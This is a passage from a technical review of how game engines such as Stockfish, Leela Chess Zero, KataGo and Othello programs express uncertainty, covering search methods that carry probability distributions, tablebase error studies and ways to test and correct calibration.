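Suppose a = 1, b = 0 and σ = 3 discs, and the program is testing whether the deep value reaches a bound of +4. A shallow search gives +10, so the predicted deep value is 6 discs, or two standard deviations, above the bound. If the errors are normal, the chance that the deep value reaches the bound is 97.7%. The program skips the deep search if it requires 95% confidence but runs it if it requires 99%. Lower confidence levels make the search faster but less reliable.

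Othello programs such as Edax show a confidence level of this kind beside the search depth, so users can tell a selective search from a complete one. Of the signals in this section, it is the closest to a reported probability, because it is based on an explicit model of error. But it applies to each decision to skip a deep search, not to the move the program chooses. One search may contain thousands of these decisions, and although many mistakes would not affect the chosen move, a single one could change it. A level of 95% therefore doesn't mean that the move has a 95% chance of being best.

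The confidence level also depends on how well the fitted error suits the position. If σ is 3 discs on average but 6 in unsettled positions, the same lead of 6 discs gives only 84% confidence there. The model also predicts the result of a deeper search, so it inherits the errors of the program's evaluation. Near the end of an Othello game, however, the deep search can reach the final position. Its result is then exact, and the fitted error measures the distance from the true result.

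### Chessify's confidence reading

Chess players can now get a single number that claims to summarise these signs. Chessify, a service that runs chess engines on cloud servers, introduced a reading called Confidence, meant to tell users how far they can trust the current evaluation. It combines:

- the number of positions searched and the depth reached
- whether the score and the best move have stayed the same over recent depths
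- the gap between the best move and the alternatives
- signs of trouble inside the search, such as repeated searches of the same position
- how full the engine's memory of analysed positions is, which counts for less

Several of these overlap with the signals that Stockfish uses for its clock, and showing them to the user is an improvement on showing only a score. The reading is available only for engines that report win, draw and loss probabilities. Some engines, including Koivisto and Viridithas, return only one line of play, so Chessify leaves out the gap between moves and the stability of the alternatives for them. The same reading may therefore mean different things for different engines.

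Chessify's announcement does not give the weights, the formula, or any figures on how often evaluations with a high reading later changed or proved wrong. Without such figures, a user can't treat a reading of 90 as a 90% chance of anything. A simple test would be to record the reading after 30 seconds, let the engine run for an hour, and count how often the move or the score changed at each level of confidence.

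Some of the signals could also mislead. Two equally good moves lower the confidence reading, although choosing either does no harm. Lan and colleagues' tolerance handles this case. In the Kramnik game, six depths of steadily favorable evaluations would have raised the stability part of the reading just before the engine's evaluation reversed. The signals support Chessify's advice to keep the engine running when confidence is low, but they give less support to its advice to rely much more on the evaluation when confidence is high.

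## Search methods that carry uncertainty to the final move

Visit counts, move stability and Chessify's reading all describe a search whose evaluations are single numbers. A search could instead give each evaluated position a range or a probability distribution and combine these up the tree. If it used distributions, it would end with one for each move, and anyone could use them to calculate the chance that the chosen move is best. Researchers have built such searches since the 1970s, mostly to decide where to search next. The leading engines have adopted only parts of the idea, such as KataGo's weighting of playouts.

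### From bounds to distributions

Berliner (1978), in *The B\* Tree Search Algorithm*, gave each position an optimistic and a pessimistic value. The search stops when the pessimistic value of one move is at least as good as the optimistic value of every other move. Suppose move A is worth between +0.2 and +1.5 pawns and move B between −0.5 and +0.6. The search can try to raise A's pessimistic value to +0.6 or lower B's optimistic value to +0.2. Either result is enough to choose A without knowing its exact value.

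Berliner tested B* on 1,600 simulated trees. An ordinary best-first search, which always follows the most promising line, gave up on 226 of them, while the best version of B* gave up on 71. B*'s choice of move is certain to be right only if the bounds are valid. When Berliner let 5% of positions break their parents' bounds, the search effort rose by 5% to 10%, but he did not report how often the search then chose the wrong move.

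Bounds also don't show how likely the values between them are. Berliner and McConnell (1994), in *B\* Probability Based Search*, give an example of two positions that both have the range 0 to 99. The player has three moves with that range in the first position but only one in the second, where the other moves are clearly worse. If values are spread evenly and independently over each range, the chance that some move is worth more than 80 is 47% in the first position and 19% in the second. Andrew Palay, a student of Berliner's, therefore replaced the ranges with distributions. On a book of chess tactics, his program did almost as well as Belle, the best chess computer of the time, after adjustment for hardware speed.

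Berliner's group built the chess machine Hitech to run B*, but it played so well with alpha-beta search that they set B* aside for years. Berliner and McConnell eventually completed a version that gets a realistic value for each move from a shallow search, and an optimistic value from a second search in which the player has an extra move. It treats the true value as equally likely to lie anywhere between the two. With a realistic value of 20 and an optimistic value of 250 (a pawn is 128), the chance of reaching 150 is 100/230, or 43%.

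The program used these probabilities to choose which line to search next and when to stop. In one position, only two of the 25 legal moves avoided losing material, and one of those two was far better. The program moved after 22 seconds instead of the usual three minutes. In test games, early versions scored 35% to 40% against the alpha-beta version of Hitech.

Nobody fitted the 43% to results, so it may not match any frequency. Berliner and McConnell wanted a good search order, and thought that within limits it mattered little which of several promising positions came first. They dropped Palay's full distributions because of the computing time and calculated only the chance of reaching one target value. They also wrote that the data did not "deserve the kind of high quality mathematical manipulation" that Palay's scheme involved.

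### The better of two uncertain replies

The basic step in a search with distributions is to work out the value of a position from the values of the moves available there. Suppose the player to move has two replies, with estimated chances of winning of 60% and 58%. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (2012), in *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, use a formula from 1961 for the average value of the better reply:

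mean = μ₁Φ(α) + μ₂Φ(−α) + θφ(α)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two estimates, θ = √(σ₁² − 2ρσ₁σ₂ + σ₂²) is the standard deviation of the difference between them, ρ is the correlation of their errors, and α = (μ₁ − μ₂)/θ. Φ(α) is the share of a standard normal distribution below α, and φ(α) is the height of its curve there. (The paper's definition of θ leaves out the square root.) Three correlations give these results:

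| Correlation of errors | Chance that the first reply is better | Mean value of the better reply | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 61.9% | 4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 66% | 61.2% | 4.6 points |
| 0.95 | 90% | 60.1% | 5.0 points |

With independent errors, the mean is higher than either estimate, because the second reply may still be good if the first turns out worse than it looks. With highly correlated errors, having a second reply helps little, because whatever makes the first one worse probably makes the second worse too. On the opponent's turn, the calculation uses the minimum instead, and independent errors lower the mean to 56.1%.

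A search that wrongly treats errors as independent can badly misjudge a position with many moves. Suppose 20 replies are all rated at 60%, again with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best reply is worth about 69%, with a standard deviation of only 2.6 points. If all 20 share the same error, it is worth 60%, and the standard deviation remains 5 points. The mistaken assumption therefore overstates both the value of the position and the precision of the estimate.

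When the opponent has several replies, Berliner and McConnell's program multiplies the player's chances of reaching the target against each one. With five replies and a 90% chance against each, the result is 59%. As a rough correction, the program puts replies that the same move answers into one "reply group" and counts them once. If one move answers all five, the chance stays near 90%. Berliner and McConnell justified the grouping only by its effect on the program's play.

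### What further search is worth

An engine that must choose between the two replies immediately gets 60%, not 61.9%. Learning which reply is better before choosing would add the other 1.9 points on average. With a correlation of 0.95, that gain is less than 0.1 points, although each evaluation is as uncertain as before.

The 1.9 points are an upper limit, because a real search would reduce the uncertainty without removing it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald based their approach to search on this kind of calculation, which *Rational abstract search* calls decision-theoretic. In their approach, a program should search further only if the expected improvement in its choice is worth more than the time. More search is unlikely to improve the choice if one move is far ahead or if the errors on the leading moves are nearly identical, so a wide distribution isn't in itself a reason to keep searching.

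Baum and Smith (1997) objected in *A Bayesian-Approach to Relevance in Game Playing* that standard programs search as deep as time allows and then treat the evaluations at the end of each line as exact. They modelled the uncertainty in those evaluations and used the model to direct the search to the positions that mattered most for the decision.

### Bayesian Monte Carlo tree search

Tesauro and colleagues applied the idea to the kind of Monte Carlo tree search that Go programs used before neural networks, which evaluated a position by playing a partly random game from it to the end. The method has four steps:

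1. Each position at the edge of the tree starts with a prior, a distribution for its chance of winning before any games.
2. The results of the games update the prior. If every chance of winning was equally likely at first, three wins and one loss give a mean of 67%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The plain average would be 75%.
3. The search passes the distributions up the tree, taking the maximum at the player's turns and the minimum at the opponent's. It approximates each result with a normal distribution.
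4. To choose where to search next, it adds a multiple of each move's standard deviation to its mean. Ordinary search estimates the uncertainty from the number of visits alone.

The main experiments used no board game. Tesauro and colleagues simulated trees in which each end position had a fixed chance of winning, so they knew the right answer. They counted the games needed before the preferred move was, on average, within one percentage point of the best:

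| Tree | Ordinary search, prior correct | Bayesian search, prior correct | Ordinary search, prior wrong | Bayesian search, prior wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns, 5 moves each | 480 | 290 | 1,990 | 1,240 |
| 2 turns, 20 moves each | 13,390 | 3,090 | 49,210 | 15,650 |
| 4 turns, 5 moves each | 7,330 | 2,670 | 25,170 | 11,720 |

(Ordinary search uses no prior, so its figures differ between the two cases because the trees differ.) The advantage grew with the size of the tree and was largest when the number of moves varied between positions.

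Tesauro and colleagues also compared the estimated values of the top-level moves with the true values. In the smallest trees, the Bayesian estimates were three to five times as accurate as the plain averages. The researchers did not report how often the true value fell within the stated uncertainty. When the prior is correct and the values are independent, Bayes' rule makes the distributions calibrated, apart from errors of approximation, so the trees with a wrong prior would have been the informative ones to check for calibration.

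Neither condition holds in Go. Tesauro and colleagues report that crude models of correlation, such as one coefficient for the whole game, gave no advantage over ordinary search. They saw estimating these correlations as the main obstacle to using the method in Go.

### Search with a guaranteed error probability

If the random results are independent, a search can also guarantee that its choice is right with a stated probability. Statisticians call the general problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. Applied to a game tree, this approach resembles B*, but with statistical bounds instead of bounds set by an expert.

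Suppose a tree ends in 100 positions, and a program can play random games from each. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of n independent results of 0 or 1 is off by more than w is at most 2exp(−2nw²). Using this bound, about 1,660 games per position, or 166,000 in all, are enough for every average to be within 5 percentage points of its true value with 95% probability. If all 100 intervals contain the true values, the intervals passed up the tree do too, because taking the maximum or minimum of the lower bounds, true values and upper bounds preserves their order. A move whose lower bound is above every other move's upper bound is therefore best with at least 95% probability. Practical methods need fewer games because they concentrate them where the bounds still overlap, with slightly wider intervals to allow for repeated checking.

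The guarantee doesn't require the errors in different positions to be independent. It does require that:

- the results from each position are independent of one another and have a fixed average
- the tree includes every move down to the depth at which the random games begin
- the average result of those games is the value the user cares about

An engine with a neural network doesn't meet the first condition, because it returns essentially the same number each time it evaluates the same position. Backgammon rollouts come closer to meeting it, but the guarantee would still cover only sampling error.

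### Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search

AlphaZero and its successors evaluate positions with a neural network, so their uncertainty comes mostly from what the network has not learned. In *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) try to measure the part due to limited training data, called epistemic uncertainty, and carry it through the search.

The program estimates how unfamiliar each situation is. In some experiments it counts how often it has visited the situation before. In others it trains one network to imitate a second, fixed network with random weights. The imitation is less accurate in situations where the program has had little practice, so a larger mismatch indicates less familiarity. Another output of the main network predicts how much uncertainty lies further ahead.

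The search then gives each move the average standard deviation of its playouts. If 100 playouts each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the move's standard deviation is also 10 points. KataGo's formula for independent playouts would divide by √100 and give 1 point. Oren and colleagues chose the average because the same network evaluates every position, so its errors may be correlated, and the average is a valid upper limit even if they are perfectly correlated.

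The method in *Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport* (Dam, Stenger and colleagues, 2023) can also average the standard deviations of moves, weighted by visits. However, its uncertainty falls to zero as the number of samples grows. That is right for the chance events they were studying, but it would be wrong for a network's systematic errors.

Oren and colleagues write that their search can estimate uncertainty in its values "during and post search", which is what a person deciding whether to trust a move would want. Their own aim was to make a program explore during training, by adding the uncertainty to a move's value. They tested it on these tasks:

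- **Programming in SUBLEQ**, a language with a single instruction. On the harder of two problems, the method found a correct program after far fewer attempts than AlphaZero's ordinary method.
- **Deep Sea**, a grid in which the only substantial reward is in a far corner. On a 40 × 40 grid, the program found the corner in 94% of runs, after about 10,500 steps on average. A version that estimated uncertainty without passing it through the search found it in 91%, after about 22,800 steps. The ordinary program never found it in 20 runs.
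- **MinAtar**, a set of simplified video games, where the method did about as well as the ordinary program.

None of these is a two-player board game. To check the uncertainty estimates, Oren and colleagues compared maps of them with visit counts during one training run in Deep Sea. The search's estimates were higher in positions that led to unexplored parts of the grid, and they followed this pattern more consistently than the network's single predictions did. This shows that the estimates tend to be higher in less familiar positions, but not that the true value lies within one standard deviation of the estimated value as often as it should.

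A learned model can also be wrong about familiar positions. The mathematics behind the method assumes that the model is right on average, but a Go network may consistently misjudge a shape even after training on millions of positions that contain it. The estimated uncertainty is then low because the shape is familiar.

In *The Second Type of Uncertainty in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020) send another quantity up the search tree, an estimate of how much of the tree below a move remains unexplored. Two moves with the same number of visits can differ greatly if one of them ends the game at once. The estimate starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the search has covered everything below the move. It helped most in single-player tasks with small searches. In the middle of a chess game, it would probably stay close to 1 for almost every move, so it would be a poor way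 to tell them apart.

### Recent work on Go

*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* (Cheng, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) uses uncertainty to choose which positions a Go program should learn from. The method uses a measure called label change rate to find uncertain positions in the program's games against itself. It then starts new variations from those positions with the moves that the search ranked second, and combines the results to get less noisy training values. Ten variations per game worked best. Sample efficiency improved by 58.5% early in training on a 9×9 board and by 47.3% late in training on a 19×19 board. These figures show that the measure finds useful training positions, but they don't show whether it could help a user judge how far to trust a finished engine's move.

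*Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a model with a "belief" output, meant to estimate confidence in the current position, and a gate that suppresses moves when that output signals high risk. The model is intended to play well on a home computer without search.

Yaghoubi and colleagues call the belief output calibrated, but they include no calibration curve and don't define what the output is trained to match. Their main evidence is that move predictions are more accurate when the belief error is lower, but both could improve as training goes on. They report 30% fewer endgame blunders without saying how they counted them, and they give no match results. The paper therefore offers little reason to rely on the output when choosing between an engine's move and a person's.

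### Why the leading engines do not do this

Computing time is part of the explanation. In simulated trees, Tesauro and colleagues' search ran about seven to eight times slower than ordinary search. When they allowed a tenth of a millisecond for each random game, it was only 1.3 to 2 times slower. This suggests that the extra time is a bigger obstacle for Stockfish, which evaluates positions very quickly, than for KataGo or Leela Chess Zero, which spend most of their time running a large network.

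Distributions would also weaken alpha-beta's cut-offs, though this too is an inference. In Plaat's example, the search skips the remaining replies to a move worth at most 2 because another move is worth 3. If the two values had independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, their order would have a 24% chance of being wrong. The search would then have to examine more replies or accept some risk of missing a better move, as Othello programs do with ProbCut.

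Correlated errors are the best-documented obstacle to carrying uncertainty to the final move. Tesauro and colleagues encountered them in Go, and KataGo became stronger by correcting mistakes that its network repeats across the search tree. Oren and colleagues' upper limit is safe, but it applies to each move separately, so it doesn't measure the uncertainty in the difference between two moves.

Testing probably also discourages developers from using distributions. Stockfish's developers judge changes by game results, so a change that produced accurate final uncertainties but slowed the search would fail. This is an inference, since no engine project has said that it rejected distributions for this reason, but it fits the history of Hitech, whose developers put B* aside because alpha-beta was already winning.

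These obstacles matter less for analysis than for competition. A program could run an ordinary search, then pass uncertainties up the finished tree once. Tesauro and colleagues needed only about a dozen arithmetic operations to combine two distributions, and KataGo already predicts an error for every position its network evaluates. The developer would still have to estimate how those errors are correlated, for example from positions whose true values are known.

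## Checking whether the estimates are calibrated

Researchers can also use positions with known values to test the estimates that engines already report. A test of calibration has five steps:

1. Choose the question. A win probability predicts the result of a game, while eXtreme Gammon's percentage is about whether a play is best.
2. Choose a standard of truth, such as the results of certain games or a tablebase.
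3. Collect positions like those in which people will use the estimate, and record the engine's number for each.
4. Group the positions by stated probability.
5. In each group, compare the stated probability with how often the event happened.

### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram has one point for each group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the engine is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of positions in each group. The Brier score, which doesn't require groups, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower is better for both measures.

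Suppose a Go engine gives these win probabilities in 100 positions, each from a different game:

| Stated probability | Positions | Wins | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |

The engine is overconfident in both its high and low estimates. Its expected calibration error is (40 × 10 + 20 × 0 + 40 × 10)/100, or 8 percentage points. The 90% group adds 32 × 0.1² + 8 × 0.9² = 6.8 to the Brier total, and the other groups add 5.0 and 8.8, so the Brier score is 20.6/100, or 0.206.

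A program that gave 54% in every position, the overall share of wins, would have a calibration error of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.248. The Brier score penalises it for failing to separate won positions from lost ones. (The software documentation winference's *Calibration Metrics* equates perfect calibration with a Brier score of 0, but this program shows that to be wrong. A score of 0 requires every forecast to be 0% or 100%, and correct.)

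Small groups make these measures noisy. With 40 positions forecast at 90%, the observed rate has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the 10-point gap in the example is only about two standard errors. The textbook chapter *model calibration* warns that a reliability diagram doesn't show how many cases each point represents, and that some groups of equal width can be nearly empty. Stockfish's win probabilities are mostly below 5% in level positions, so ten equal-width groups would put nearly all of those positions in the first group. Positions from the same game also share a result. Stockfish's September 2026 fit used about 53 positions per game, so its 109 million positions carry much less information than 109 million separate games would.

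### Calibrated but no help with deferral

A person deciding when to overrule an engine needs the probability that the engine's move is a mistake. Suppose an engine errs in 50 of 1,000 positions. One program assigns a 5% risk of error to every position. Another assigns 1% to 900 positions, where the engine errs 9 times, and 41% to the other 100, where it errs 41 times. Both programs are perfectly calibrated. But a person with time to check 100 positions can use the second program to pick the 100 riskiest, which contain 41 of the 50 errors. With the first program, they can only pick at random, and 100 random positions would contain about 5 errors.

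A calibrated win probability may be a poor guide to whether the engine's next move is a mistake. An engine that estimates a 55% chance of winning may be choosing between two equally good moves, and one that estimates 99% may be about to play a move that gives up the win.

### Four standards of truth

| Standard | What it can test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The engine's own games | Forecasts of those games | The engine may misplay the position for both sides |
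| Human games | Forecasts for similar players | Results depend on the players' skill and choice of openings |
| Much longer search | Whether the evaluation or move will change | The longer search may share the error or add a new one |
| Exact answers | The evaluations and moves themselves | They exist only for small games and simple positions |

A forecast can be calibrated for the engine's own games and still be far from the exact answers.

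Spight wrote in his 2018 thread that Go engines' win rates are "not actually win rates of anything known". They are closest to results from training games, which include some random moves. Leela Chess Zero's developers correct the training data for blunders caused by these moves, and describe this as one of several changes that make the engine's forecasts more realistic. A fair test would use new games, played at the settings people use for analysis. The settings matter, as *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) found for chess openings in games between deliberately weakened copies of Stockfish.

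Human results can differ from an engine's forecast even when its evaluation is right. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) selected 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluated as equal to within a tenth of a pawn at depth 28. These positions occurred about 16 million times in a sample of Lichess games from October 2025. In a typical position, White scored about two percentage points more or less than the players' ratings predicted.

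To rule out chance, Park measured these deviations in two non-overlapping groups of accounts. Among positions from the same opening family, each extra point of deviation in one group was associated with about 0.69 extra points in the other. The side with the worse results also took longer over its moves. These positions may be harder for one side to play, or they may attract players who handle them better than their ratings suggest. Park's data do not distinguish between these explanations, and neither would mean the score of zero was wrong.

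Some errors in an engine's evaluations don't show up in its own games or longer searches, and only exact answers can reveal them. Tablebases give exact answers for chess positions with up to seven pieces, and other programs solve Connect Four and some Go endgames. But people rarely need an engine's evaluation of a position that a database has already solved, and error rates in those positions may not carry over to middlegames.

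### Leela Chess Zero against tablebases

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested version 0.27 of Leela Chess Zero on every three- and four-piece position in nine endgames where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. A slower win was not a mistake. In a longer thesis with the same title, Haque (2021) added 830,716 positions from a random sample of one five-piece endgame, king, queen and rook against king and queen. The error rates were:

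| Playouts per move | Four pieces, weak network | Four pieces, strong network | Five pieces, strong network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.23% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.83% | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.56% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

With the strong network and 1,600 playouts, Leela made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions. The error rate in the five-piece endgame was about 65 times as high, though Haque chose that endgame partly because it is difficult. Without search, the network erred most often in wins and draws whose length was rare in the tablebase. In the four-piece endgames with 400 playouts, Leela made mistakes only where the result took many moves to prove.

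Haque and colleagues did not test whether Leela's mistakes could be detected from its own numbers, and they left the accuracy of its evaluations to future work. But they did trace individual errors. In one position, White has a pawn one step from promotion against a rook, and three king moves to consider, two of which win and one of which only draws. On a scale from −1 to +1, the network gave the drawing move 0.91 and the winning moves 0.85 and 0.39. An evaluation of 0.91 is an expected score of about 96%, so it gave no sign that the move only draws, and the search preferred that move until about 12,000 playouts. The network's priors for the three moves were 0.32, 0.28 and 0.28, but this closeness doesn't show that the network was unsure which moves won, because the priors could be the same if all three did.

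In a second position, a race between two pawns, the network chose the winning move without search, but the search switched to a move that led to a draw. The evaluations after the two moves were 0.11 and 0.15, both close to a draw. After about 2,200 playouts, the search reached positions further along the winning line that the network rated above 0.99, and from 2,700 playouts the search chose the winning move.

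A five-piece position in Haque's thesis is evidence against using either move stability or a longer search to judge whether a move is correct. Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 playouts, then switched to a move that only draws. A different drawing move had the most visits for over 76,000 playouts, from playout 3,753 to playout 80,187, before the search settled on another winning move. A researcher who treated the result after 50,000 playouts as the truth would have marked the correct early choice as a mistake.

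### Stockfish and Leela compared

Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (2023), compared Stockfish 15.1 with Leela 0.29 on about 18 million positions from 17 endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%. Drawn positions with a queen against a rook were among the hardest, with error rates of 9.6% for Stockfish and 4.6% for Leela. When the researchers repeated the test on four sets of positions with searches of 400 positions per move, both engines made far fewer mistakes, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish.

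The comparison may be unfair to Stockfish, whose network evaluates positions but does not predict moves. The researchers also set both engines to a rating of 2850. In Stockfish, that setting is designed to weaken play, so some of its mistakes may not reflect its evaluations.

This study came closer to testing whether the engines' scores reflected their errors. In four-piece positions where only one engine went wrong, the researchers calculated how much value the wrong move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. The average was −408 when Leela erred and 282 when Stockfish erred, with standard deviations of 1,739 and 1,476. They concluded that both engines rated their wrong moves as weak, and that Leela did so more accurately. Averages with opposite signs and such wide spreads are weak support for that conclusion. The calculation also left out positions that both engines played correctly, so it can't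 show whether a user could have told the mistakes from correct moves in advance.

The study does show that easily visible features can help predict errors. In endgames with king, queen and rook against king and pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in won positions came when the pawn was under attack, compared with 57.5% of its correct moves. Its error rate was therefore about 0.39% when the pawn was under attack and 0.08% when it was safe. With king and rook against king and pawn, mistakes were instead more common when the pawn was safe, so a warning based on this feature would have to be fitted to each endgame separately.

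### KataGo against perfect play

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on Go endgames made up of small separate areas, which an exact solver can analyse one at a time and then combine. The puzzles come from a book on the mathematics of Go, and with perfect play White wins each by half a point. The researchers also created easier positions, some by playing out perfect games from the puzzles and others from parts of one large puzzle. The strong network chose a winning move at these rates:

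| Positions | Number | Without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of one large puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller then doubled the number of search visits ten times, up to 102,400. The strong network's success rate rose at first but later fell. Small errors also add up over a game. With 100 visits, KataGo chose correctly in 98.3% of the positions from perfect games, but when it played on from such positions against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of them.

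In the two failures that the researchers traced, KataGo's win rate and lower confidence bound did not reveal the errors. One puzzle had a single winning move, but both numbers stayed below 40% for every move, and after 25,600 visits nearly all the search went into a losing move. A user would have concluded that the position was probably lost and that KataGo had chosen the best available move. In the other puzzle, both numbers stayed high for losing moves as well as winning ones. KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later abandoned it for a losing one.

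These puzzles are unusually hard for KataGo, because many moves differ by less than a point while half a point decides the game. The results are good evidence that its confidence bound can miss errors, but they don't show how often that happens in ordinary games.

### Exact answers in smaller games

Two studies from July and September 2026 used games that computers have solved. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-style programs to play Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players remove squares from a grid and try not to take the last one. In 60 Connect Four games against itself, the standard program matched the solver on 78.5% of moves. In 56 positions reached by random moves, it matched the solver on only 59%. (The solver prefers faster wins, so some of these mismatches may have been slower wins.)

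Even after the researchers used the solver's answers to help train the program, it played better in its own games than in random positions. On a 10 × 11 Chomp board, it played 60 games without a mistake but chose correctly in only 29 of 35 random positions. Checking only its own games would therefore have missed these errors.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) measured the accuracy of evaluations directly, as the average absolute difference between a program's evaluation and the exact value. They tested programs on Connect Four and on the connection game Hex, played on a 7 × 7 board. AlphaZero's evaluations became more accurate when it used more search during training. A simpler method, which learns from looking one move ahead, produced even more accurate evaluations. But more accurate evaluations don't guarantee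 better decisions. In Connect Four, the simpler method, choosing moves by looking one move ahead, narrowly lost its match against AlphaZero with 512 playouts per move.

Their measure, average absolute error, also can't test calibration, because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose a program can't tell apart ten positions, of which seven are won and three lost. An honest forecast of a 70% chance of winning each position has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an error of only 0.30. The Brier score ranks them correctly, with 0.21 for the 70% forecast and a worse score of 0.30 for the 100% forecast.

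### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies grouped an engine's moves by its stated confidence and counted the mistakes in each group. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) comes nearest, by examining a chess network on puzzles where it chose the wrong move. The network's average win probability was 21.6% on these puzzles and 63.0% on those it solved. Its evaluation is therefore related to its mistakes, but a low figure is a useful warning only to someone who already knows that the position is a winning puzzle, because in an ordinary game the player might be losing. A more useful sign may be that in 97% of the missed puzzles, the network rated the position after the correct move higher but still chose a different move. A program could look for such disagreements, but some would also occur when the chosen move was fine.

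A direct test would use endgame positions from real games and an engine without access to tablebases. The engine would search each position for a fixed number of playouts, and the researcher would record the win, draw and loss probabilities, the gap between the two best moves, their shares of the visits, and how recently the preferred move had changed. The researcher would then use a tablebase to check whether the chosen move was a mistake.

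The researcher would use half of the games to fit a model that predicts mistakes from the recorded numbers. They would then use the other half to draw a reliability diagram and count how many mistakes fall in the 1% of positions with the highest predicted risk. The sample would have to be large, because at Leela's five-piece error rate of 0.028%, a million positions would contain only about 280 mistakes. For KataGo, Husna and Müller propose measuring win-rate errors separately for winning moves, where the win rate should approach 100%, and losing moves, where it should approach zero.

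### Calibration measurements from 2026

The best calibration figure for chess comes from a model that uses an engine's evaluations as input. *Well-Calibrated Result Probabilities and Human Move Prediction for Elite Classical Chess* (2026) combines Stockfish's evaluations with a network that imitates human moves and other information about the position and the game. The model was trained on about 266,000 slow games between players rated at least 2400. On 4.17 million positions from 47,000 other games, its expected calibration error was 0.002, an average gap of 0.2 percentage points. An engine's output can therefore support very well-calibrated forecasts for a defined group of players. These forecasts are about the game's result, not whether Stockfish's move is right, and a small average error can hide larger errors that cancel within a group of forecasts.

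Stockfish's developers check their own curve against game results but rarely publish a measure of the fit. In 2021, they described the fit only as "quite good", according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210628-1913* (2021). The September 2026 refit suggests how far the displayed figures can drift. It used games played by development versions in the second half of August, when the curve's midpoint was still 385 internal units. In those games, a side with an evaluation of 304 units and 58 points of material on the board won half the time. If the old curve had about the same spread as the new one, it gave that side a 21% chance of winning, which was almost 30 points too low even for games Stockfish played against itself.

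No one appears to have published a reliability diagram for KataGo's win rates or for the chance that a chess engine's chosen move is best.

### Recalibration

A fitted curve can correct estimates that are consistently too confident or too cautious. Stockfish's win probabilities come from such a curve. Temperature scaling, which Lan and colleagues applied to a network's priors, also corrects estimates, using a single number, the temperature T. For a win probability p, it divides the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by T. The user chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the results in a separate set of examples, as *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes.

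The overconfident Go engine from the start of this section needs a T of about 1.6. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, and dividing by 1.6 gives 1.37, which corresponds to 80%. The same division turns 20% into 30% and leaves 50% unchanged, so the estimates for all three groups match the observed frequencies.

Recalibration changes the numbers but not their order, so an engine that rates a lost position above a won one will still do so afterwards. Recalibration can easily fix estimates of the risk of error that rank positions well but have the wrong numbers, but it can't fix estimates that are the same for every position.

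The correction also holds only for games like those used to fit it. For example, *Structural pressure networks and the collective resolution of high-pressing sequences in football* (2026) used temperature scaling on a model that predicts whether a team's attempt to win the ball back will succeed. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting, the predictions had almost exactly the right spread. In five league seasons from outside the original data, the model predicted a success rate of 19.4%, but the actual rate was 24.2%.

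Chess has the same problem. Lichess fitted its curve to games by players rated 2300 on its site. The blog post *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* points out that this curve underestimates grandmasters' chances of converting an advantage in slow games, and fits a new one to grandmaster games. Changing the engine can matter as much as changing the players. According to Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024), the default estimate of the chance of a draw ranged from 43% to 65% across Leela networks, so a correction fitted to one network could be badly wrong for another.

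Anyone who wants to use an engine's percentages for a new group of players can check them against that group's games. Testing whether an 80% estimate is accurate to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 games, with one position from each.

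## Positions where engines are confident and wrong

Good average calibration can hide very large errors in rare kinds of position. Suppose an engine gives a 99% chance of winning in each of 100,000 positions and wins 99,000 of them. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated on average, but half of the 1,000 losses could come from one kind of position that makes up 0.5% of the sample and that the engine always loses. The forecast for those positions is wrong by 99 percentage points, yet a test on 250 positions would contain only about one of them. An opponent who knows about such positions can aim for them in every game.

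### Circular groups in Go

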